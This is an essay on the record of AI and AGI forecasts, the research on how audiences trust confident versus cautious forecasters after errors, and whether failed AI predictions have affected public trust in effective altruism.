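By mid-August AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also produce a simple story game. Cotra thought AI had met the harder maths target "in spirit" by proving new results, though people told her it still couldn't explain them well enough to write a publishable paper. AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, and she couldn't find a documented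 case of it organising even a child's birthday party.

She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, but cautioned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. She had also given a 10% chance that AI would carry out all AI research without humans by the end of 2026. With under a month left, people still choose the research priorities at the leading companies, so this probably won't happen, which is the outcome she considered 90% likely.

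### Predictions that came too early

Overoptimism about AI dates back to the start of the field. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Muehlhauser (2016) studied such forecasts for Open Philanthropy because people often told the organisation that AI had been repeatedly overhyped. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and the early 1970s, and that later writers exaggerated how widespread it was.

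More recent examples are easy to find. By September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five. It counted one as a success, AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years
- Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
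- Sam Altman's suggestion that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025
- Amodei's forecast about code

One success in five is a poor record, but the website features the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably more extreme than most. It is also debatable whether Altman's prediction failed, because he said only that agents *might* join the workforce, and programmers did start handing work to them that year. Hinton's and Musk's predictions failed much more clearly, since hospitals still need radiologists and no AI in 2025 was smarter overall than every human.

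Whether some forecasts have failed depends on how they were worded. In a 2023 podcast, Amodei said that in two or three years AI might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. In a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, a Forum user distinguished this from his later forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. The first claim looks roughly right, and the deadline for the second has not passed. A critic who reads the first as a forecast of AGI will wrongly conclude that Amodei missed a deadline.

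None of these four men speaks for effective altruism. The movement has few failed AGI deadlines from recent years, but this is only weak evidence of accuracy because most of the dates its members predicted are still in the future.

### When the sceptics were wrong

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthrough in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Within 15 months AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

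*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a LessWrong post by a programmer, makes sceptical predictions that can soon be checked. The programmer expects that by the end of 2027 AI won't outperform most AI researchers or coders, speed up software projects substantially, or take many jobs outside a few fields. The job forecast could easily come true. But the post also says AI won't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", and AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have already refuted that, unless mathematics doesn't count as science. One of *AI 2027*'s authors replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median forecast, so the two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest.

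Yarrow Bouchard, who found the wording error in LEAP's first survey, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 well below 1 in 10,000. Bouchard argues that nobody has the right theory of intelligence, that scaling up today's neural networks won't provide it, and that leading researchers are confident in completely different routes to AGI. Bouchard also thinks it may be impossible to forecast a discovery, because anyone who could predict its content would already have made it.

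That last argument undermines the 0.01% estimate, because someone who can't predict when a discovery will come has little basis for being 99.99% sure that it won't come within ten years. Davidson's formula uses only how long researchers have been trying. To get a probability below 1 in 10,000 from it for the decade to 2035, one has to assume that the chance of success in the first year of AI research was below about 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic value Davidson favoured was 1 in 1,000. Bouchard may still be right that AGI won't arrive by 2035, but that would hardly show that 0.01% was a better estimate than 30%, which also implies that AGI probably won't arrive by then.

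### Why good forecasts of test scores don't date AGI

In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Two people can predict the same AI test scores for next year and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. A major disagreement between them is how much we can learn about real work from benchmark progress. If AI scores 94% on FrontierMath, both can say they expected it. The result would be evidence for Lifland's AGI date only if his view had made it more likely than Erdil's did.

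The same applies to faster AI research. Many people with long timelines doubt that AI able to automate AI research would quickly master other professions. Tadepalli points out that METR's report on Anthropic contains no evidence on whether it would.

Test results that beat the forecasts still give some people reason to expect AGI sooner, because they had put it far off on the assumption that progress on tests would be slow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once said that AI was becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines did. Revenue has since grown faster than almost anyone expected, which weakens his claim about usefulness. According to Mowshowitz, by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

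The AGI forecasts will be hard to score even when their dates arrive. The typical leader at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave AGI a 25% chance by 2030. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by then, which may not be the same event.

| By the end of 2030 | Leaders' forecast (25%) | Superforecasters' forecast (1%) |
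|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 50% | 50% |
| AGI has arrived | 96% | 4% |
| AGI has not arrived | 43% | 57% |

AGI's arrival by the end of 2030 would nearly settle whether the forecasts were right. Its absence would be only weak evidence against them, so sceptics who declare them wrong on 1 January 2031 will be claiming too much. The mid-2030s will provide a stricter test, because the leaders' median date will have passed. Forecasts with very late dates are even more difficult to test. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

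### Whose record earns deference?

Few people can judge the technical arguments about AGI, so many effective altruists rely on someone they trust. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued on the EA Forum that they should be careful about relying on Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. Around 2001 he thought his own small team could build AI that surpassed humans by about 2010. Later he was confident that one project could suddenly leap far ahead of everyone else without much computing power. Several companies have instead advanced at a similar pace, using enormous amounts of computing power.

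Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had renounced his early views long ago, and that few 20-year-olds' predictions would look good decades later. That is a fair answer to the first two examples, but not to the third. A list of mistakes also doesn't measure his overall accuracy. A full account of his record must also include his warnings about advanced AI, which he made when most experts thought it too remote to discuss.

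Yudkowsky has since criticized Open Philanthropy's forecasting record, arguing that its long timelines did harm. A funder that expects AGI decades from now has less reason to spend heavily on reducing AI's dangers, and its grants influence what everyone else in a small field works on. Cotra's revisions support part of his case, because by 2022 she thought her 2020 median had been about ten years too late. But she never ruled out an early arrival, giving it a 15% chance by 2036.

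One respondent argued that Yudkowsky's record has the opposite problem. Yudkowsky says he mostly answered "I don't know" when asked for dates. But he bet the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030, tweeted that today's young children might not live to see kindergarten, and attacked forecasts of 2050 far more often than forecasts of 2027. From this the respondent inferred that Yudkowsky's median for AI capable of destroying humanity was about 2028–2030. The respondent's own median was about 2037. If such AI arrives after 2037, Cotra's published dates will have been closer than Yudkowsky's implied ones. Yudkowsky could fairly object that a bet and a tweet don't establish a median, but that would leave very few of his forecasts that anyone can score.

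Cotra has many more. She came third among the 421 people in Epoch AI's survey, which is good evidence that she understands near-term progress but much weaker evidence about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of its tournament's participants on 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term dangers, and found almost no correlation. It can repeat the comparison in 2030, when the tournament's next questions come due.

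## Do people stop trusting a forecaster who was confident and wrong?

People usually stop trusting a confident forecaster if the mistake is plain to see. In most experiments, people rate a confident adviser who makes a clear error below a cautious one who makes the same error. When people can't see the error, or would have to pay to check, they tend to follow the confident adviser. Forecasts of AGI in the 2030s are closer to this situation, but anyone will be able to check the dates in *AI 2027* within a year or so.

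### A listener who keeps score

Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be well informed or bluffing. A well-informed source is right 90% of the time when it claims 90%, and 60% of the time when it claims 60%. A bluffer is right 40% of the time whatever it claims. If the source claims 90% and turns out to be wrong, the listener's credence that it is well informed falls from 50% to

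(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

The same miss after a claim of 60% lowers it only to 40%.

| Claim | Trust after a hit | Trust after a miss | Trust after two misses | Hits needed to regain 50% after one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 14% | 3% | 3 |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 31% | 1 |

This listener is hard to fool. When both claim 90%, a bluffer ends up with 36% trust on average and a well-informed source with 64%. The bluffer would keep more trust, 48%, by claiming 60%.

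The listener should also learn very little when an unlikely danger fails to appear. Suppose a source gives AGI a 10% chance by some date, and the listener thinks the source is equally likely to be well informed, in which case the chance really is 10%, or alarmist, in which case it is only 1%. If the date passes without AGI, the listener's confidence that the source is well informed should fall from 50% to about 48%.

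The model assumes that the listener checks the outcome and remembers the stated probability. Real listeners often do neither.

### Witnesses and financial advisers

Early experiments seemed to contradict each other. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Price and Stone called this a "confidence heuristic", meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

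Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues ran two experiments on how an error affects the credibility of confident and unsure courtroom witnesses. Jarrett (2007) describes them in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which a key witness was either certain or unsure and either did or didn't get a time wrong. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when the time was right, but less credible when it was wrong.

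In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. Then they believed the unsure witness more. The error had nothing to do with the accident, so a confident mistake on one subject can damage trust on another, which matters for a movement that gives advice on both AI and malaria.

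*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) offers several explanations for the conflict. Price and Stone's two advisers always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, and they were right about 18 of 24 stocks. The overconfident adviser was about 15 percentage points more confident, so students who judged each stock separately would have seen him come closer to the truth three times out of four. The students also apparently had no money at stake, which gave them less reason to keep track of the advisers' accuracy.

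Averaging the scores would have shown that the adviser was overconfident. If a stock has a 65% chance of rising, an adviser who says 65% has an expected Brier score of 0.2275, and one who says 80% has an expected score of 0.25 (lower is better). But the adviser who says 80% looks better in the 65% of cases where the stock rises.

AI forecasts could produce the same illusion. When AI test scores and revenue keep beating expectations, the people who predicted the most progress look like the best forecasters, including any who would have predicted it regardless of the evidence.

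### When checking costs something

Sah and colleagues then tested what happens when mistakes are harder to see. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each person got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure of a ten-pound range, and cautious ones were 30% sure. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

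In the second study, 377 people did a similar task with five photographs. Some got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some could buy it, and some got none. The table shows how credible participants rated the advisers, where higher means more credible.

| | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Study 1, wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |
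| Study 2, right five times, free feedback | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Study 2, wrong five times, free feedback | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Study 2, no feedback | 3.54 | 3.20 |

With free feedback, participants gave the lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong, as the model predicts. But they cared more about whether advisers were right than about whether their confidence was justified. An adviser who is justifiably 30% sure each time will miss five times in a row 17% of the time and be right five times in a row only about once in 400. Five misses are consistent with that stated confidence, yet participants rated the cautious adviser who always missed far below the cautious one who was always right. Modest forecasters will probably lose some trust when they miss, even if they did nothing wrong.

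Sah and colleagues also measured advisers' influence by how far participants moved their own guesses towards the advice. In the first study, participants moved 84% of the way towards advisers who had been right and 54% of the way towards those who had been wrong. Advisers' confidence made no significant difference. So a confident error hurt an adviser's reputation more than a cautious error, but didn't clearly reduce their influence more.

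Without feedback, people moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's advice and only 60% of the way towards a cautious one's. People could earn up to two lottery tickets on each photograph, and when feedback cost one ticket, they bought it only about 22% of the time. Confidence made people less likely to buy the feedback that would have shown it was unwarranted. Some 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a cautious one.

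### Overconfidence that people can disown

A forecaster can also sound certain without making a claim that anyone can check. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) suspected that this was why some overconfident people keep their standing after they fail.

In their first experiment, 444 people chose a partner for a test that could win them money. One candidate was confident about their performance in a practice round and the other was not. Some participants read statements in which the confident candidate claimed to have beaten "the vast majority" of people. Others watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round, but one sprawled across the chairs and spoke boldly while the other hunched and mumbled. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average.

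Later experiments varied how easily participants could connect the body language with the task. In one, some participants were told that the candidates' gestures showed confidence in their answers, and others that the gestures showed confidence in general. In another, about 300 students judged two business advisers who each made one good decision and one bad one. Some students watched the videos with sound and read how confident each adviser was, while others watched without sound.

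| How the person showed confidence | Chose the confident person before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| Stated a claim about the practice round | 68% | 40% |
| Body language only | 69% | 67% |
| Body language, about the task | 83% | 47% |
| Body language, in general | 77% | 63% |
| Adviser's decisions, with sound and written confidence | 71% | 42% |
| Adviser's decisions, silent video | 73% | 56% |

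People who stated their confidence were at first chosen more often than the cautious person, but less often once they were shown to be wrong. Those who expressed confidence through body language with no clear link to the task were still chosen more often. The same gestures counted against them when participants could connect them with a particular failure. Tenney and colleagues call the lack of a clear link "plausible deniability" and suggest that people can also create deniability by attacking whoever reports the error.

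If an AI forecaster publishes "50% by 2030", critics can quote the number. Someone who gravely tells audiences that everything is about to change may seem more certain while leaving nothing to check. A vague definition of AGI also makes it harder to show that a forecaster was wrong. The public could therefore end up punishing the forecasters who are easiest to hold to account. But forecasters who publish a probability have also said how likely they are to be wrong, which gives them an honest defence that Tenney's boastful candidates didn't have.

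That defence works only if listeners accept it. In 2008 MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney tested how people choose between opposing witnesses to an accident, and concluded that witnesses' credibility depends on whether their beliefs were justified. A forecaster who can show that a failed forecast was reasonable at the time may therefore keep more trust than the error alone would suggest.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

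Forecasters sometimes exaggerate because they fear that honest doubt will make them look weak. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested whether it does in 11 studies with 4,806 people, who forecast an uncertain event after getting advice. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice included uncertainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions that people did, however, dislike it when a confident adviser added "probably".

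So people seem to want advisers who are confident in their own competence, without requiring them to be certain about the world. A forecaster can show that competence while admitting uncertainty, for example by saying "I'm 60% sure, and here is how I got that number" instead of "I don't know".

Studies of official statistics and science have had similar results. In a talk, Rude (2023) cited several, including van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in which experts who gave ranges did not necessarily lose credibility. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of numbers.

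Audiences differ in how they judge confidence, though. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people a short test of whether they stop to question their intuitive answers. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, but high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation really was predictable. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Someone who is 90% sure about next year's AI revenue and 50% sure about AGI by 2033 may therefore seem more expert than someone who is 90% sure of both.

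Using numbers also helps forecasters when an unlikely event happens. *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) compared forecasters who had called an outcome "unlikely" with others who had given it a probability such as 20%. When the outcome happened anyway, those who had used numbers lost less credibility. People probably take "unlikely" to mean that something won't happen, but understand that an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five.

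Sceptics face this problem as much as enthusiasts do. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025. If the listener in the model knew nothing else about them, that miss would cut the listener's trust in them from 50% to about 4%. The right response is to look at the other 37 settled questions too, but few people who hear about a miss this large will do that.

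### False alarms and tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Roughly three quarters of those issued in the US are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas that had had more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

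*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern US. The share of tornado warnings that were false alarms in a person's county didn't predict whether they took shelter. People also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates were unrelated to their county's actual record.

Each method has a weakness. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and people who answer surveys may exaggerate how carefully they respond to warnings. The surveys make it unlikely that people consciously keep track of false alarms, but people might still react more slowly after many of them without knowing why. Together, the findings suggest that false alarms can reduce people's response to warnings, but that some people still listen even when 75% of warnings are false alarms.

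Tornado warnings have advantages that AGI forecasts lack. Sheltering for half an hour is a small sacrifice, and people see real tornadoes regularly enough to remember why the warnings exist. Someone who changes careers because of an AGI forecast gives up much more, gets no such reminder, and may be angrier if the forecast fails.

In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 people and found that they were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happened. The studies don't establish that the public would really blame them, and in the model a listener has almost no reason to punish someone for a 10% warning that comes to nothing.

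### Experiments with AI warnings

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how the date of an AI forecast affects people. Their study, whose abstract appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. Together, the three forecasts made people more worried about technological unemployment than reading no forecast did. But earlier dates generally didn't worry people more than later ones, and none of the three forecasts increased support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation.

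According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased people's worry about losing jobs. The researchers suggested, but didn't test, that it may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, short timelines can reduce credibility as soon as people hear them, before anyone can show they were wrong. However, a significant effect for only one of the three dates doesn't show that the dates had different effects, because the three results could still be close together.

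The survey took place in March 2024, and 2026 is now almost over, so Menon and Zhang could ask the same people whether they remember the forecast and whether it changed how they see AI experts. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that follows people from an AGI forecast to its failure.

Confident warnings about AI can persuade a willing audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

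Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while among self-described experts, 20% lowered theirs and nobody raised them. That fits the laboratory results, since newcomers were least able to check what they heard. But newcomers also had the most to learn, so the same pattern would appear if the arguments were good. The audience had chosen to come, one of the researchers was promoting his own book, and nobody surveyed the audience later to see whether the change lasted.

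The general public responds differently. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study meant to help campaigners mobilise people, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children worked best. If these results hold, forecasts that AI will end software jobs could reach people who ignore forecasts of AGI. Those people will find it much easier to tell whether their own jobs have gone than whether AGI has arrived.

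### From one adviser to a movement

A movement has many forecasters, so some of its confident claims will fail even if everyone is well calibrated. If 20 members each make a 90% forecast about a different subject, the chance that at least one fails is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Critics can quote a failure and supporters a success, but a single forecast is little evidence of the movement's overall accuracy.

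How much one forecaster's failure should reduce trust in the movement depends on how closely listeners connect the two. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the forecaster is exactly as reliable as the movement, because both reason the same way, and a 70% chance that their reliability is unrelated. If the forecaster fails after claiming 90%, the listener's trust in the movement should fall from 50% to 39% (0.3 × 14% + 0.7 × 50%). After a failed claim of 60%, it should fall to 47%. A newcomer who thinks the forecaster speaks for the whole movement would lower it to 14% after the 90% claim, or to 40% after the 60% claim.

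The movement can disown forecasters by saying they spoke only for themselves. This is often true, since the typical EA Forum voter's median date for AGI was 2035, eight years after the year in the title of *AI 2027*. But outsiders will be less likely to believe it if the movement promoted the forecast while it was attracting attention.

Members also influence one another's confidence. In *The social transmission of overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and Tenney (2021) found in six studies that people became more overconfident about their own performance after seeing overconfident peers, but only when those peers belonged to their own group. The studies did not cover forecasts of world events. If confidence in forecasts spreads in the same way, the most confident members could change how much certainty others consider normal, and many members would then be wrong at the same time.

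Overconfidence is harder to correct when a forecast takes years to test. Sah and colleagues point out that predictions by politicians and consultants are often too vague, conditional or distant to check, and that confidence can then benefit the forecaster. A forecaster who is sure of AGI by 2035 can win readers, donations and recruits for almost a decade before the forecast fails. By then, the people who have to explain the failure may not be the ones who benefited from the forecast.

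Most people who hear a forecast will never check whether it came true, just as most participants didn't buy feedback even at the price of a lottery ticket. But a journalist or a website that grades predictions can check once and give everyone else the feedback for free. The easiest predictions to check are well-known forecasts with a year in the title, however carefully hedged, and memorable phrases from sceptics, such as Gary Marcus's "pure fantasy" about AI's breakthrough in mathematics.

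## Have AI forecasts changed how far people trust effective altruism?

There is no good evidence that AI forecasts have changed how far the American public trusts effective altruism. The main surveys ended in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, and very few of the people surveyed were familiar with the movement. Several influential people have said that the forecasts were discredited, but most were already critics. The only suggested cause of distrust with survey data behind it is the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and those data show only a correlation.

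### Few Americans know the movement

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, runs a survey of US adults called Pulse. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) covers 4,890 people who answered between July and September 2024. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) adds about 5,600 people who answered between February and April 2025.

In both waves, 12% of adults said they had heard of effective altruism. That figure means little, because 8% also said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. So they asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words. The strict test required a clear reference to a core idea of the movement, or to a person or scandal connected with it. A vaguer answer that hinted at the core ideas passed the loose test.

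| | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Say they have heard of effective altruism | 12% | 12% |
| Pass the loose test | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Pass the strict test | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Positive / negative views, loose test | 70% / 22% | 65–70% / 20–28% |
| Positive / negative views, strict test | 51% / 38% | 65–70% / 20–28% |
| Positive / negative views of a description, among people new to the idea | 64% / 9% | 57% / 7% |

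The movement's popularity under the strict test seems to have jumped in about six months, but only 39 people passed that test in 2024, so the 51% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Including the 34 people who passed only the loose test brings the total to 73. If each wave finds about that many people who know the movement, and 70% of them like it, that share would have to fall by about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance, so Pulse could miss a considerable loss of trust.

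The researchers could measure opinions much more precisely among people who didn't know the movement. They showed these people a short description of it, which mentioned global poverty, factory farming and risks from AI. Positive reactions fell by seven points between the waves, mostly because more people were neutral. The fall was largest among Republicans (from 59% to 50%), older people and people with less education.

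*AI 2027* appeared near the end of the second wave, so it can't explain much of this fall. The revision of its dates in late 2025 came after that wave and played no part. Rethink Priorities doesn't seem to have published a third wave, so the public's reaction to either event is unknown.

The general public may also be the wrong group to ask. Earlier work by Rethink Priorities suggested that awareness of effective altruism at elite US universities could average over 10%, and a few hundred people in government and technology may matter more to the movement than millions of others. One reader of the 2024 results asked for surveys of people in technology, policy and animal welfare. Moss agreed that these would be valuable if someone paid for them, but argued that broad public opposition can make it hard to act even on ideas that elites support.

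### FTX as a baseline

FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried publicly promoted effective altruism and gave money to its causes. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) writes that Bankman-Fried was the movement's "standard bearer" until he was convicted of fraud. He is serving 25 years in prison for the fraud. In early 2025, about 20% of US adults said they had heard of him, more than said they had heard of effective altruism.

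In the second wave of Pulse, Rethink Priorities found that people who knew about both FTX and effective altruism rated the movement lower than people who knew only about the movement. The average ratings were 4.4 and 5.6 under the strict test, and 4.5 and 5.5 under the loose test. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But people who know about FTX probably follow the news more closely, and may have come across other reasons to dislike the movement.

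The first wave provides more direct evidence. Nine people mentioned FTX when they explained what effective altruism was, and all nine viewed the movement negatively. They made up more than half of everyone with a negative view. Mentioning FTX was enough to pass the strict test, which helps explain why the people who passed it looked so hostile in 2024.

Judging by the published percentages, about 20 of the 39 people who passed the strict test were positive and 15 were negative. Without the nine who mentioned FTX, 20 of 30 would be positive (67%) and six negative (20%), close to the results of the second wave. These figures are rough because the researchers weighted the percentages to represent the whole population.

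One reader concluded from the 2024 figures that people like the movement less the more they know about it. Moss replied that the strict test measures how sure the researchers are that someone has encountered the movement, not how much that person knows about it. Someone could pass with an answer full of mistakes.

Most people who knew of effective altruism still thought well of it after one of the most famous frauds in recent history. A missed AI forecast is much less serious and would probably affect public opinion less. It matters more to people who work on AI or AI policy, because a forecaster's record is directly relevant to whether they should listen.

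### A warning from 2023

In 2023, after many prominent AI scientists and company heads had publicly warned that AI might cause human extinction, a researcher who studies such risks wrote on the EA Forum that the campaign to warn people might have succeeded too early. The researcher thought dangerous AI was probably more than 10 years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30, but had noticed colleagues outside the field getting the impression that it was imminent.

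The researcher imagined how 2023 would look from 2028 if progress was slower than people had been led to expect. AI would have brought benefits and some ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction. Politicians who had risked their reputations would feel foolish, and people would remember the warnings as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that many now cite as a failed prophecy of collapse. The real danger might only be starting then, and it would be harder to persuade anyone to take it seriously.

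One reader answered that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. The researcher agreed that this was a strong counterargument. Another reader thought impressive progress would have the opposite effect, because people would enjoy AI's benefits, see little large-scale harm, and blame safety advocates for holding back something wonderful.

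The researcher's warning applied only if AI progressed slowly. AI has progressed much faster than in the researcher's scenario, and 2028 is still more than a year away, so events haven't tested the warning yet. But people did make the predicted complaint in 2025, when progress briefly seemed disappointing.

### The backlash of late 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after much hype, but many users found it disappointing, and talk of an AI investment bubble spread. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to an MIT Technology Review feature, quotes two Trump administration officials who took this as a refutation of the doomers. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

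Then the AI Futures Project moved its dates later. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI hype, reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry and felt he had been sold a false story. Marcus himself said that the United States had built its national policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. As evidence of the scenario's influence, he noted that Vice President Vance had mentioned it and that talking points in Washington resembled it. He also complained that the podcasts he thought the White House listened to had refused to let him reply.

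Krishnan was wrong that anything had been proved, because 2027 had not begun and the forecasters' median dates were later than that. The group also moved its dates earlier again in 2026. But Krishnan had some reason to feel misled, since a busy official could easily have taken the year in the title as the group's central forecast.

Marcus made his own bold forecast that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. If he is wrong, his argument against *AI 2027* will apply to him too.

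These reactions also don't show that anyone lost trust. Marcus had called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction" when it came out, so he had little trust to begin with. Sacks and Krishnan came from technology investing and opposed strict regulation of AI, which gave them a reason to say the forecasts had failed even if they had never believed them. If Marcus's account is right, Krishnan is the most plausible case of someone who believed the forecast and then felt deceived.

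In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, an essay from early 2026, Marcus argued that people who warned of imminent AGI had given AI companies free publicity, helped them grow rich, and persuaded the government that the technology was vital to national survival. He suggested this was "perhaps in part" why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reacted so aggressively when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones. He also quoted the writer Casey Mock, who said that the predictions of people worried about AI had been wrong "nearly without exception".

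Marcus blames the forecasts for two opposite problems: officials believed them too readily, and the public may ignore a true warning when AGI does arrive. Both could happen, one after the other. But he offers no evidence that Hegseth would have behaved differently without the forecasts. AI companies were making the same claims, with far more money and better access to government.

Some of the people who fear AI most shared part of his worry. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, told MIT Technology Review that she feared a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". She wants people to take AI's dangers seriously, so she had no reason to exaggerate the damage. But she was predicting how others would react, so her remark doesn't show that people had already stopped listening.

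Toner was one of 20 people interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Most of them expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before, but denied that this weakened their case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Toner thought that even if AGI was only a possibility in the next 30 years, many people should be working on it. She also pointed out that forecasts had shortened by much more, from many decades to between a few years and 20. Kokotajlo called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

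### Has anyone actually cried wolf?

A New York Times columnist had said that people were starting to discount warnings about AI because companies kept releasing new models and the world did not end. Around the start of 2025, a writer on the EA Forum checked several prominent versions of this complaint and found that none cited a specific prediction of catastrophe that had failed.

The writer then asked on Twitter for examples. Nobody supplied a dated prediction of catastrophe that had turned out false, though a few replies had some merit. One policy group had proposed strict rules for models trained with as little as 10²³ calculations, a threshold that existing, apparently harmless models had already passed. The writer thought the proposal was a mistake that contributed to the impression of false alarms. But proposing to regulate something isn't the same as predicting that it will cause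 a disaster if left unregulated.

Critics had also criticized the forecasts of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner who helped invent modern neural networks. In 2023 he predicted that AI would be smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so the forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043. The writer was less comfortable with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mostly refuses to give dates and so can postpone the predicted disaster forever.

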